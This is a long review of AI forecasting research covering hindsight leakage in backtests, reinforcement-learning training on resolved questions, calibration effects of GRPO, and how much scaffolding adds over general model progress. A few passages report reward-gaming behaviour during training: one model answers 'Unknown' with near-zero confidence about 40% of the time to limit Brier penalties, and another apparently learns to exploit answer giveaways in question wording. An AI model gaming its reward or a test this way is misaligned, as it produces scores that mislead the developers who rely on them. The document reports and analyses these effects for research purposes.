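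Even a page that hasn't changed can leak information about later events by ranking high in search results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic, featured prominently in the results. They can't prove that later events caused this ranking, since nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018. Using stored copies of pages doesn't solve this problem if a live search still ranks them. FutureSearch's search tool, for example, runs a live search and then removes every page for which it has no stored copy, so today's rankings still determine the order. Wang and colleagues instead rank pages using only word statistics from their archive. This reduces the leak but is a cruder way to rank pages.

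Finally, the questions themselves can give away the answer. One dataset, generated from news reports, includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

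Questions written in advance can also leak their answers if researchers keep only those that have been settled. For example, someone might ask in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, and a researcher might use the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can be known in 2025 only if it is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset had resolved early in this way and could be answered without forecasting.

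For the second edition of Bench to the Future, FutureSearch wrote 1,417 questions and collected the relevant pages before anyone knew the outcomes. This removes much of the bias from hindsight, but someone has to plan each new question set months in advance. Wang and colleagues' method can create a question set for any past date their news archive covers.

### Telling a model to pretend

The easiest remedy would be to tell a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 when answering 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and the rest had resolved after every model's cutoff. If the models had been able to comply, they should have scored about equally well on both sets.

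The models still did better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed the problem, since about 98% of the explanations mentioned nothing from after the pretended date. Models trained specifically to reason had larger gaps than the others.

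The older questions may have been easier, so the best evidence comes from comparing two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training stopped earlier. On later questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. This is only one pair of models, but a general difference in skill can't explain the result.

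Researchers often check for leakage by comparing one model's scores before and after its cutoff. But models know most about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge gradually goes stale. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove that scores from a single backtest can't separate this effect from leakage. They also tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. To detect leakage, researchers need something else, such as a second model with a different cutoff whose knowledge ages in the same way. They can also look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually.

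### What a 5% leak can do

Suppose a backtest has 1,000 questions. Without leakage, system A would have a Brier score of 0.1150 and system B 0.1110, so B is slightly better. But A's searches return leaked information on 50 of the questions.

Zhang and Stadie describe leaked information as moving a forecast some fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times its original size, and the Brier score squares it. The average score therefore improves by

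share of questions leaked × honest score on those questions × w(2 − w)

A leak that moves a forecast halfway to the actual outcome (w = 0.5) improves the Brier score by 75% as much as knowing the answer would. For example, if a forecast made without the leak is 40%, the leak raises it to 70%, and the event happens, the score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, where 0 is perfect.

| Leaked questions | What A learns | Improvement | A's reported score |
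|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 0 | 0.1150 |
| typical (honest score 0.115) | half | 0.0043 | 0.1107 |
| typical (honest score 0.115) | the answer | 0.0058 | 0.1093 |
| surprising (honest score 0.36) | half | 0.0135 | 0.1015 |
| surprising (honest score 0.36) | the answer | 0.0180 | 0.0970 |

A overtakes B in every case with a leak, and in the last case the leak's effect is more than four times the real gap between them. The last two rows may be more realistic than the others, because Zhang and Stadie expect leakage to help most when an outcome was both surprising and widely reported.

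A comparison can be unfair even when all systems use the same search tool, because some may exploit leaked information better than others. Alur and colleagues tested several models in their system on a set of prediction-market questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.1195 (lower is better). They then found that 17% of gpt-oss-120b's news searches had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and called its apparent lead "a mirage".

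Small leads in backtests therefore deserve little weight. In *Do Your Own Research*, the trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.002 on 265 questions. All the systems used the same three layers of leak filtering, but leaked answers to three typical questions could have produced that lead.

### Two claims of parity

In 2024, Phan, Khoja and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety published *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. They backtested a system on 177 Metaculus questions and reported a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system was ahead only after Platt scaling, which they didn't apply to the crowd's forecasts. Without it, the system scored 0.0999. Knowing the answers to four typical questions would have been enough to produce the 0.0018 lead. Danny Halawi, a ForecastBench researcher, found that the result didn't hold up on different questions, and raised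 doubts about GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. The claim is now mainly of historical interest.

Alur and colleagues made a much more careful case for Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster in November 2025. On 498 past questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The system still scored better after Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that gave the superforecasters their best score.

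On the 76 market questions, the system was given market prices and scored 0.075, while the superforecasters, who had also seen market prices, scored 0.074. The prices therefore didn't give the system an unfair advantage. Without them it scored 0.085, so it may be weaker where no market exists.

Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. If each question took ten searches and the leaks were spread evenly, about 15% of questions would have at least one leak. But when they removed everything their leak detector had flagged, the score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1161 (before the final adjustments). The detector had missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample, so the true effect may be somewhat larger, but it would have to be many times larger to account for the lead of 0.003.

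Leakage through training data is slightly harder to rule out. The report gives both October 2023 and 31 May 2024 as the cutoff for the underlying model, OpenAI's o3. If the later date is right, the training data ended less than two months before the forecast date of 21 July 2024, a shorter gap than Paleka and colleagues recommend.

The live test on 64 prediction-market questions ruled out leaked outcomes, but it was small. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. If their forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, luck alone could easily produce that gap. In a much larger backtest, with 1,610 questions drawn from 322 markets, the market was more accurate, scoring 0.111 to the system's 0.126. The live result shows that the system's accuracy didn't collapse once leakage was impossible, but it can't establish parity with superforecasters,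 none of whom took part. AI systems still trailed superforecasters on the live version of ForecastBench in March 2026.

### Tests that need no outcome

Developers can also check forecasts for contradictions before the outcomes are known. If a system gives each of the only two candidates in an election a 60% chance, at least one forecast must be wrong. Someone could sell it a bet on each candidate for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that candidate wins. They would collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. Lowering both forecasts to 50% would improve their combined Brier score from 0.52 to 0.50, whoever won.

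Other checks compare answers to related questions. The chance that the Norhaven metro opens by April can't be lower than the chance that it opens by March. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance of a strike, a 40% chance that the metro opens on time if there is a strike, and a 95% chance if there isn't. The overall chance of opening on time should then be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 78.5%. If the system answers 90% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. Paleka and colleagues, citing earlier tests, describe current models as not very consistent.

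These checks work even for questions about 2040, but they can only find errors that produce contradictions. A system that gives one candidate 90% and the other 10% passes, even if it favors the wrong one. A system that wrongly treats the metro's safety certificate as lost could give low but consistent probabilities to every opening date. Training a system to be consistent might therefore make its mistakes consistent without making it more accurate.

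Researchers can also compare forecasts with current market prices. Alur and colleagues did this for 1,750 open markets and found that search brought their system's forecasts much closer to the price. This is reasonable evidence that search helps, since prices are usually fairly accurate. But a system that copied the price would get a perfect score, and a system that used information not yet reflected in the price would score worse.

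## Training models on how events turned out

Developers can use past questions with known answers to both train and test forecasting models. They train the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The method already worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer immediately. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to prediction-market questions. Its fairly small model roughly matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, with about half the calibration error.

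### One question, four forecasts

Most of these experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, apply it as follows:

1. The model receives a question and some news from before a cutoff date.
2. It writes four separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
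3. A program scores each probability against the outcome.
4. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write the answers that scored above average, and less likely to write the others.

Suppose the model's four forecasts that the Norhaven metro line will open in time are 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the true probability is 80%. *Future-as-Label* uses the log score as its reward, but this example uses the Brier score because it is easier to calculate by hand. The score is given a minus sign so that higher is better. If the line opens in time, the rewards are −0.25, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01. Their average is −0.0975, so the reward for the 90% forecast is 0.0875 above average.

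| Forecast | Above or below average if the line opens | If it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.153 | +0.298 | −0.063 |
| 70% | +0.008 | +0.058 | +0.018 |
| 80% | +0.058 | −0.093 | +0.028 |
| 90% | +0.088 | −0.263 | +0.018 |

Subtracting the average removes the luck that all four forecasts share. A delay would give most of them bad scores, but only the differences between their scores affect training. Training also gives every word of an answer the same credit, so it reinforces a silly argument that happens to end in a good number.

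### Why one outcome is a noisy teacher

The 80% forecast has the best expected score, as it should under a proper scoring rule, but it never scores highest once the outcome is known. Training favours the 90% forecast most if the line opens and the 50% forecast most if it doesn't.

Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but slowly. The 80% forecast beats the 90% forecast by 0.01 on average, while the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08. With 64 similar questions, the expected gap equals one standard deviation of the noise in the average, and with 256 it equals two. These counts cover only one kind of mistake on one kind of question, so developers want thousands of questions.

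Levy tested the effect of this noise on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model earned more reward the closer it came to the right answer. Another learned from random yes-or-no results, which were "yes" 60% of the time if the answer was 60. After 512 problems, the first model got about 75% right and the second about 65%, which was no better than a model rewarded only for correct formatting. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they settled on forecasting 50% for everything.

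Levy had more success using market prices as the target, because a price of 80% is a much less noisy training signal than a single "yes". But a model trained this way learns to imitate the crowd, including its mistakes, and can learn only from questions that have an active market.

Another way to avoid the noise is to ignore outcomes and reward good reasoning. Chai, Liao and colleagues had a second model grade the searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping at each stage of a forecast, with a heavy penalty for invented facts (*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, 2026). They did this because they had examined 150 runs on 30 live questions and found that flawed reasoning reached the right answer about as often as sound reasoning. If this held generally, it would undercut their method, because better reasoning wouldn't produce better forecasts,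 but with only 30 outcomes it may not hold.

On 126 live Polymarket questions from around the start of September 2026, the best model had a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.221 for the untrained model and 0.134 for the market. A better scaffold and training on example runs produced most of that gain, bringing the score to 0.162 before the new reward was introduced. On 229 ForecastBench questions, the reward seemed to help more, improving the score from 0.192 to 0.151. But a second training algorithm with the same reward reached only 0.176, so the result may depend heavily on the details of training.

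### How a proper score can produce overconfidence

Standard GRPO then divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the Norhaven example, that standard deviation is 0.093 if the line opens and 0.206 if it doesn't, so the division gives the "yes" case more than twice its proper weight relative to the "no" case. The expected value becomes +0.50 for the 90% forecast and +0.41 for the 80% forecast, and the model learns as if the event were 90% likely.

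*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this error compounds, because the imbalance grows as the forecasts become more extreme. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. Bereket and Leskovec then trained a small language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%), so counting only right answers would not have revealed the problem.

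*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a model trained to forecast world events. Several forecasting projects, including *Future-as-Label*, now leave the division out. Levy kept it, and added a note in October 2026 saying that this weakens the thesis's results on training with outcomes.

The choice of reward can cause other problems. Chandak and colleagues trained a model called OpenForecaster on open-ended questions, which require it to give an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. Rewarding only correct answers left it badly calibrated. With only a Brier-type reward, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a cautious guess received very little reward even when it was right. Adding a bonus for correct answers reduced this to about 4%.

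The choice between the Brier and log scores seems to matter less. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions with five different proper scoring rules. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, and the trained versions scored between 0.165 and 0.173. The log and Brier versions differed by only 0.0005, while repeated runs with the same one of these two rewards but different random seeds differed by up to 0.005.

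### Where the questions come from

Prediction markets offer ready-made questions with well-documented outcomes. *Do Your Own Research* took its training questions from Polymarket, keeping only those with at least $5,000 in trades and a price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date. But people have to write market questions, so there aren't many. The topics were also narrow, with about three quarters of this set concerning politics, cryptocurrency or finance. Chandak and colleagues add that yes-or-no questions give noisy rewards, because a model that reasons badly still has a good chance of being right.

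News articles can supply far more. Chandak and colleagues had one model write up to three questions about each article and another model check them. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. This produced about 745,000 candidate questions. The checker rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer, and chose the best remaining one for each article. More than 40% of the chosen questions gave away the answer in their wording, so the checker rewrote or discarded them. Removing questions with numerical answers or about older events then left 7% of the original candidates.

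Filtering the questions mattered more than having more of them. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than on 30,000 with only the giveaways removed.

*Future-as-Label* generates questions about what might happen next using only news published up to a certain date, which makes it much harder for a question to hint at its own answer. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads later news and decides what happened, and the researchers discard any question it can't settle with high confidence. Gemini will sometimes be wrong, but it never sees the forecasts, so a forecaster can't earn more reward by tailoring its forecasts to please Gemini. The later comparison of scoring rules used the same procedure. One of its questions, dated 3 December 2025, asks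 whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March, and comes with ten summaries of recent news.

Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks by asking about each event on several dates. Their model, AlphaBet, had a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a version trained on one date per event. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. But all the forecasts for an event share one outcome, so adding dates reduces the effect of luck less than adding events would.

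### Five experiments

The forecasting company Mantic ran the third experiment in the table and described it in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Mantic's system does the research first and gives the model the results as fixed text. OpenForecaster and *Future-as-Label* also supply the news in advance, while AlphaBet and the model in *Do Your Own Research* learn to search as they train.

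| Experiment | Base model | Training questions | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues, December 2025 | Qwen3-8B | about 52,000 from news, 2,000 from Metaculus | correctness plus Brier | better Brier-type score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 open-ended questions |
| *Future-as-Label*, January 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 from news | log | Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions |
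| Thinking Machines, March 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000, generated by a model | Brier | Metaculus baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) |
| Ye and colleagues, October 2026 | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 market events on several dates | Brier | Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 events (0-to-2 scale) |
| *Do Your Own Research*, October 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 from Polymarket | Brier | 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, on 265 questions |

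Results can't be compared across rows because the questions and scales differ. In all five experiments, though, open models improved a lot and caught up with larger ones. Some had plenty of room to improve. Qwen3-32B, for example, started at 0.247, about what it would have scored by answering 50% every time. After training, it beat a Qwen3 model seven times its size, which scored 0.211. AlphaBet ended up level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624 on the same events. None of the five experiments trained a leading commercial model, so they don't show how much such a model would gain.

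### A lead of 0.002

*Do Your Own Research* reports that its model finished ahead of every frontier model it tested, at about 5% of the cost of Opus 4.5 (1.1 cents per question instead of 24). The lead over Opus was 0.002, with no margin of error given, which is too small to show that the model forecasts better. If the two systems' forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, luck could easily move the gap by 0.006 on 265 questions. Confirming a real difference of 0.002 could take as many as 10,000 questions. Retraining with another random seed might also reverse the order, judging by the variation of 0.005 in the comparison of scoring rules. The small model's leads over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models, between 0.019 and 0.032, are less likely to be luck.

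The scores are also poor. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either system. Declining to answer also scored 0.25, so a system that declined every question would have come first. The questions were hard, since the researchers had left out those whose market prices implied a nearly certain answer, but the market price still scored 0.189. The systems could make only three searches per question, and strict leak filters blocked some of the pages they tried to read.

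The models' ranking also depends on hiding the market price from them. Showing the price improved the frontier models' scores by at least 0.055 and the small model's by about 0.04, which would put Opus ahead.

The model's lower cost is more impressive than its slight lead over Opus 4.5, because a much cheaper model that performs about as well would be useful even if it were slightly worse. But the paper doesn't test the newer Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

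### Calibration, searching or knowledge?

Much of the improvement in these experiments is better calibration. In *Future-as-Label*, the calibration error on Metaculus questions fell from 0.22 to 0.10. In the comparison of scoring rules, it fell from 0.11 to 0.04 with the log reward. Discrimination improved much less there. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the untrained model gave the event that happened a higher probability 72.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% to 75.1% for the trained versions.

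A statistical breakdown in the same paper attributes about 60% of the gain from the log and Brier rewards to removing a systematic bias in the probabilities. Platt scaling can correct that kind of bias in seconds, without retraining. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for comparisons between outcome training and a separate calibration step, using the same data, model and computing budget. Until someone runs those comparisons, it is hard to say how much of the benefit needed reinforcement learning. Some of it probably did, since the breakdown also indicates that the Brier-trained model used more of the relevant information, and Platt scaling can't add information.

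Ye and colleagues separated searching from judgment more directly. They saved the articles their model found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. Every model scored better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one when both used the same articles. Training therefore improved both skills, but better judgment improved the score about four times as much as better searching. More than half of the improvement in judgment remained when the models saw no articles.

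*Do Your Own Research* puts more emphasis on searching. Its model went from 3.8 search attempts per question to 2.25, mainly because it stopped repeating searches that had found nothing. But in a variant with search switched off, calibration error still fell from 0.170 to 0.103, so learning to search can't explain all of the improvement.

The models show little sign of having learned much about current events. In one published run with a forecast date in June 2026, the trained model from *Do Your Own Research* still listed the result of the 2024 US presidential election as an uncertainty. Mantic's experiment is harder to interpret because its training questions run to December 2025, while its test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of that year. During training, the model could have picked up facts that postdate the test, an opportunity the rival models didn't have. Some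 of its seven-point gain may therefore be hindsight.

### New subjects and later dates

Some of the benefit of training carries over to unfamiliar questions. *Future-as-Label* trained a model on machine-written questions, and the model improved by 27% on human-written questions from Metaculus, compared with 19% on new questions from the same generator. AlphaBet, trained on prediction-market events, also improved on FutureX, where its score fell from 0.612 to 0.528 (lower is better).

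Trained models have more difficulty when the question format changes or when they get information in a different way. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions didn't help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added some yes-or-no questions to the training data. When Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to their own base model and let the model search for itself, its Brier score on their main test worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. The method trains a model on articles chosen for it, and the trained model searched and read less than the untrained one.

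The trained models could also forecast less accurately if base rates change. Only 27% of the training questions in the comparison of scoring rules resolved "yes", and after training the models gave low probabilities more often. That helped on test questions with a similar share of "yes" answers (28.5%), but it could reduce accuracy on a set where most events happen.

The evidence on later dates covers only short periods. OpenForecaster's main test ended four months after its last training question, and AlphaBet's ended three months after. Neither test shows whether the benefit would last through a year of new events or a change in what people ask about.

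Live tests avoid hindsight altogether. Lightning Rod Labs (2026), the company behind *Future-as-Label*, reported in July that its model Foresight-v3, which runs on a single graphics processor, ranked fourth on ForecastBench's tournament board, with an overall index of 67.7 compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters. But entrants on that board see market prices, and Murphy found that the company's entries from autumn 2025 did not significantly beat a simple rule based on prices and base rates.

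## What dedicated work adds to general model progress

A team that spends a year building a forecasting system competes with every general model released during that year. If a new model forecasts as well on its own as the old one did inside the team's scaffold, the team gained only a head start. The team keeps its lead if the scaffold also improves the new model's forecasts.

Telling these cases apart takes two comparisons. Running one model with and without the scaffold shows how much the scaffold adds. Running the older model with the scaffold against a newer plain model shows whether the advantage has outlasted a generation. Suppose the scaffold adds 8 points to the old model, and the new model alone scores 9 points above the old one. The scaffold's future then depends on how the new model does inside it:

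| New model with the scaffold | Scaffold's remaining gain | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 0 | the new model already does what the scaffold did |
| 17 points | 8 | the scaffold helps both models equally |
| 22 points | 13 | the better model gets more out of the scaffold |

Tournaments can't settle this cleanly, because bot makers change their scaffolds and their models at the same time. They do allow a rough estimate.

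### Where "nine months" comes from

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of general model progress. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat their plain baseline by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the scaffolds were worth 5.6 to 12.2 months of progress, with a midpoint of 8.9. The monthly rate is consistent with the gap of roughly 16 points that Metaculus reports between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released 18 months apart.

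If the plain bot gives a 60% probability to what happens, a bot that is 5 points better gives it about 63%, and one that is 11 points better gives it 67%. The plain bot already gets a news search and submits a combination of five forecasts, so the estimate covers only what bot makers add beyond that.

Picking the five best bots exaggerates the gain, because bots reach the top partly through luck. The top ten bots in spring 2026 had 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide, so luck typically moved a bot's average by about 2.2 points. If twenty equally good bots had independent luck of that size, the best five would finish about 2.7 points above their true level. Subtracting this from the fall figures leaves a gain of roughly 2 to 8 points, or three to nine months. Twenty is a guess, but picking the best bots makes scaffolds look better than they are whatever the number. Scoring the same bots in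 a later season would remove this bias. High places aren't all luck, since the open-source nostreambot came 9th in fall and 11th in spring.

The division also mixes two scales. Within one tournament, the gap between two bots that answer the same questions hardly depends on who else competes, so the 5 to 11 points are sound in that respect. But Metaculus tracks general models on a separate leaderboard, which it says has its own scoring method. Wilson and Bash describe a third ranking, which Metaculus produces by removing everyone else's forecasts and scoring the plain bots against one another.

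Scores from these rankings can't be compared directly because bots face different rivals in each. In the spring 2026 results from Metaculus, the winning bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points in the full tournament, and the best plain bot, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, averaged 11.3 in the plain-only ranking. The 7.6-point difference is therefore meaningless. A fairer comparison uses the full tournament alone, where GPT-5.1 finished 18th, so its total was below the tenth-place bot's 3,750 points. Over about 295 questions, that means an average below 12.7, at least 6 points behind GreeneiBot2.

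Even that gap isn't all due to scaffolding, because bot makers could switch to newer models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten highest-placed makers who answered Metaculus's survey had used GPT-5.4.

### From first place to eighteenth

Plain models used to do very well in these tournaments:

| Season | Best plain model's place |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 4th (GPT-4o) |
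| October–December 2024 | 6th (o1-preview) |
| January–March 2025 | 1st (o1) |
| April–June 2025 | 2nd of 96 (o3) |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 (GPT-5.1) |

The fall from 14th to 18th place is smaller than it looks because the field grew. The best plain model finished just outside the top 10% of entrants in both seasons. The larger drop came between mid-2025 and fall 2025.

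Metaculus thinks models have become better at using scaffolds, which could explain why plain models lost their high places. A change in the entrants could also explain it. In the first four seasons, using a leading model mattered most, and a plain bot with the latest model could beat an elaborate scaffold around a weaker one. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey used a leading model. Metaculus concluded from the survey that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone has such a model. Plain models could therefore have lost their high places even if scaffolds added no more than before.

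Wilson reports that the team of ten engineered bots gained about one point on the Pros between spring and summer 2026. The change has a p-value of 0.784, which implies a standard error of about 3.6 points. Normal progress of 0.9 points a month would also add 3.6 points over four months, so the result is compatible with both normal progress and none.

### Better prompts and longer reasoning

Prompts are the easiest part of a scaffold to change, and Metaculus tried to improve them automatically. It optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to those of the Metaculus community. The new prompt beat the old one by that measure but did worse in live forecasting in fall 2025, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the old one, over about 350 questions. Metaculus suggests several possible reasons, including out-of-date community forecasts and an unrepresentative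 set of questions. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles also did badly in both rounds of these experiments, though the samples were small.

Metaculus concluded that prompting alone can't lift a weaker model to the level of a leading one, so its *FutureEval* says that scaffolding is worth nine months of model progress only when added to the right model. That conclusion fits less well with the later plain-only ranking for spring 2026, where GPT-4.1 with an optimised prompt came seventh of 65 with 6.84 points, narrowly ahead of the much newer GPT-5.2 at its standard setting, with 6.47. But their 95% intervals overlap almost completely, so the order may well be luck.

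Longer reasoning had a clearer effect. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the version that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, but the pairs weren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions. For GPT-5.1, the average rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points. That gain is about as large as the gain from a good scaffold, and it requires more computation but no forecasting expertise.

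### A check from ForecastBench

ForecastBench provides a separate estimate in different units. Bastani and colleagues found that the best models' adjusted Brier scores improved by about 0.016 a year. On the questions that Alur and colleagues took from ForecastBench, averaging ten runs and then recalibrating improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1076. At 0.016 a year, general model progress would take about eight months to produce the same improvement. This estimate relies on a backtest of a single system, but it is close to Metaculus's.

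The date of parity also suggests that dedicated work helped. Engineered systems matched superforecasters about four months earlier than Bastani and colleagues had projected when the benchmark was just opening to outside systems. That gap is well within the projection's margin of error, so it could be due to chance.

In November 2026, Alexander judged that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised forecasters and would match top humans by the end of the year. This was an informed impression rather than a calculation. Metaculus extended a straight line through the scores of its own plain bots and projected that they would match the Pros later, around June 2027. The projections may differ partly because ChatGPT and Claude can choose their own searches and the plain bots can't.

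Dedicated work is worth between a few months and a year by all these figures, which is consistent with what Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt assume when they argue for building protective tools early.

### Does the lead last?

Much of what a scaffold adds could soon come with the model. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes the most successful tournament approach as a standard model with forecasting-specific ways of gathering information. But AI companies are already making their models better at searching, for reasons unrelated to forecasting. In fall 2025, a Metaculus bot with agentic search came 10th, four places above the best plain one. FutureSearch also got better forecasts from GPT-5.5 when it replaced its own scaffold with OpenAI's.

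The advantage also doesn't seem to require years of expertise. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026. In the fall survey, development time had almost no correlation with score (0.08), and some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build. Some effort did matter, since everyone who reported at least 80 hours won a prize. But if a hobbyist can reproduce most of the advantage in a few weeks, a large organisation will find it hard to stay ahead through scaffolding alone.

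The same fact also supports the case for dedicated work, because a lead that takes 40 hours to build takes little work to renew when a new model appears. Renewal is necessary because older models go out of date. Metaculus cites the Daily Oracle benchmark, where models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged.

So the evidence suggests that dedicated systems stay ahead of general models as long as developers keep rebuilding them, but it doesn't yet show that their lead grows. To test this, Metaculus could freeze two or three open-source scaffolds and run each with every new model, alongside the same model without a scaffold. If the gap widened over several generations, dedicated work would be adding more as models improve. If it shrank towards zero, people who only want accurate forecasts could wait for the next model.

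### Cheaper forecasts

The case for dedicated work is stronger on cost. The company Mantic trained a forecasting agent from Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small model. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that the agent is roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at medium effort and costs one fifteenth as much per forecast.

General progress also makes AI cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At those rates, a fifteenfold saving would take between 14 months (ln 15/ln 10 = 1.18 years) and 20 months (ln 15/ln 5 = 1.68 years), so Mantic's head start in price is probably longer than the typical head start in accuracy.

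It may also be shorter than this calculation suggests. Mantic tested its own agent, and a small difference in accuracy would be hard to detect with only 200 questions. The saving would also be smaller when compared with another general model that was nearly as accurate as Fable and much cheaper.

Cheaper forecasting lets people ask many more questions. Mantic used its agent to make 100,000 forecasts of 2027 revenue and earnings per share, covering every company in the S&P 500 with and without each of 50 scenarios. It estimates that the major prediction markets cover only about 1,000 interesting global issues. Nobody would hire superforecasters to answer 100,000 questions, so a cheap forecaster can be useful here even if it is slightly less accurate than they are. However, good scores on ordinary questions don't guarantee that it will be accurate enough on questions like these.

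Developers also have to recheck their calibration corrections with each new model. This takes little effort, but it requires a supply of recently settled questions.

Metaculus now considers fitting forecasts into people's work a bigger obstacle than accuracy. It found no published test in which bots used an organisation's own documents to answer internal questions, such as whether a project will finish on time. A better general model won't supply those documents or the permission to read them, so this part of the dedicated work is the least likely to become redundant.

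### Is there a ceiling near human skill?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will stay close to the level of trained human forecasters on geopolitical events, because these events depend so much on irreducible chance. If they are right, neither dedicated work nor better models can add much more accuracy.

Chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be. If an event's true probability is 70%, even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21 on it. The disagreement is about how far the best humans are from that limit. If superforecasters typically miss the true probability by 10 percentage points, perfect forecasts would improve their score by 0.01. If they miss by 20, the improvement would be 0.04, almost half of their adjusted score of 0.086 on ForecastBench in March 2026. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because true probabilities can't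 be observed.

How much of an outcome looks like chance also depends on what the forecaster has read. An election might look like a 60% bet to someone who follows it in English, and a near certainty to someone who has read the first official results in Amharic. de Neufville reports that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. In 2025 he argued that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks AI agents can still improve a lot, because some of their flaws, such as failing to read certain web pages, look fairly easy to fix. He works with Preseen, so he has a stake in this, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

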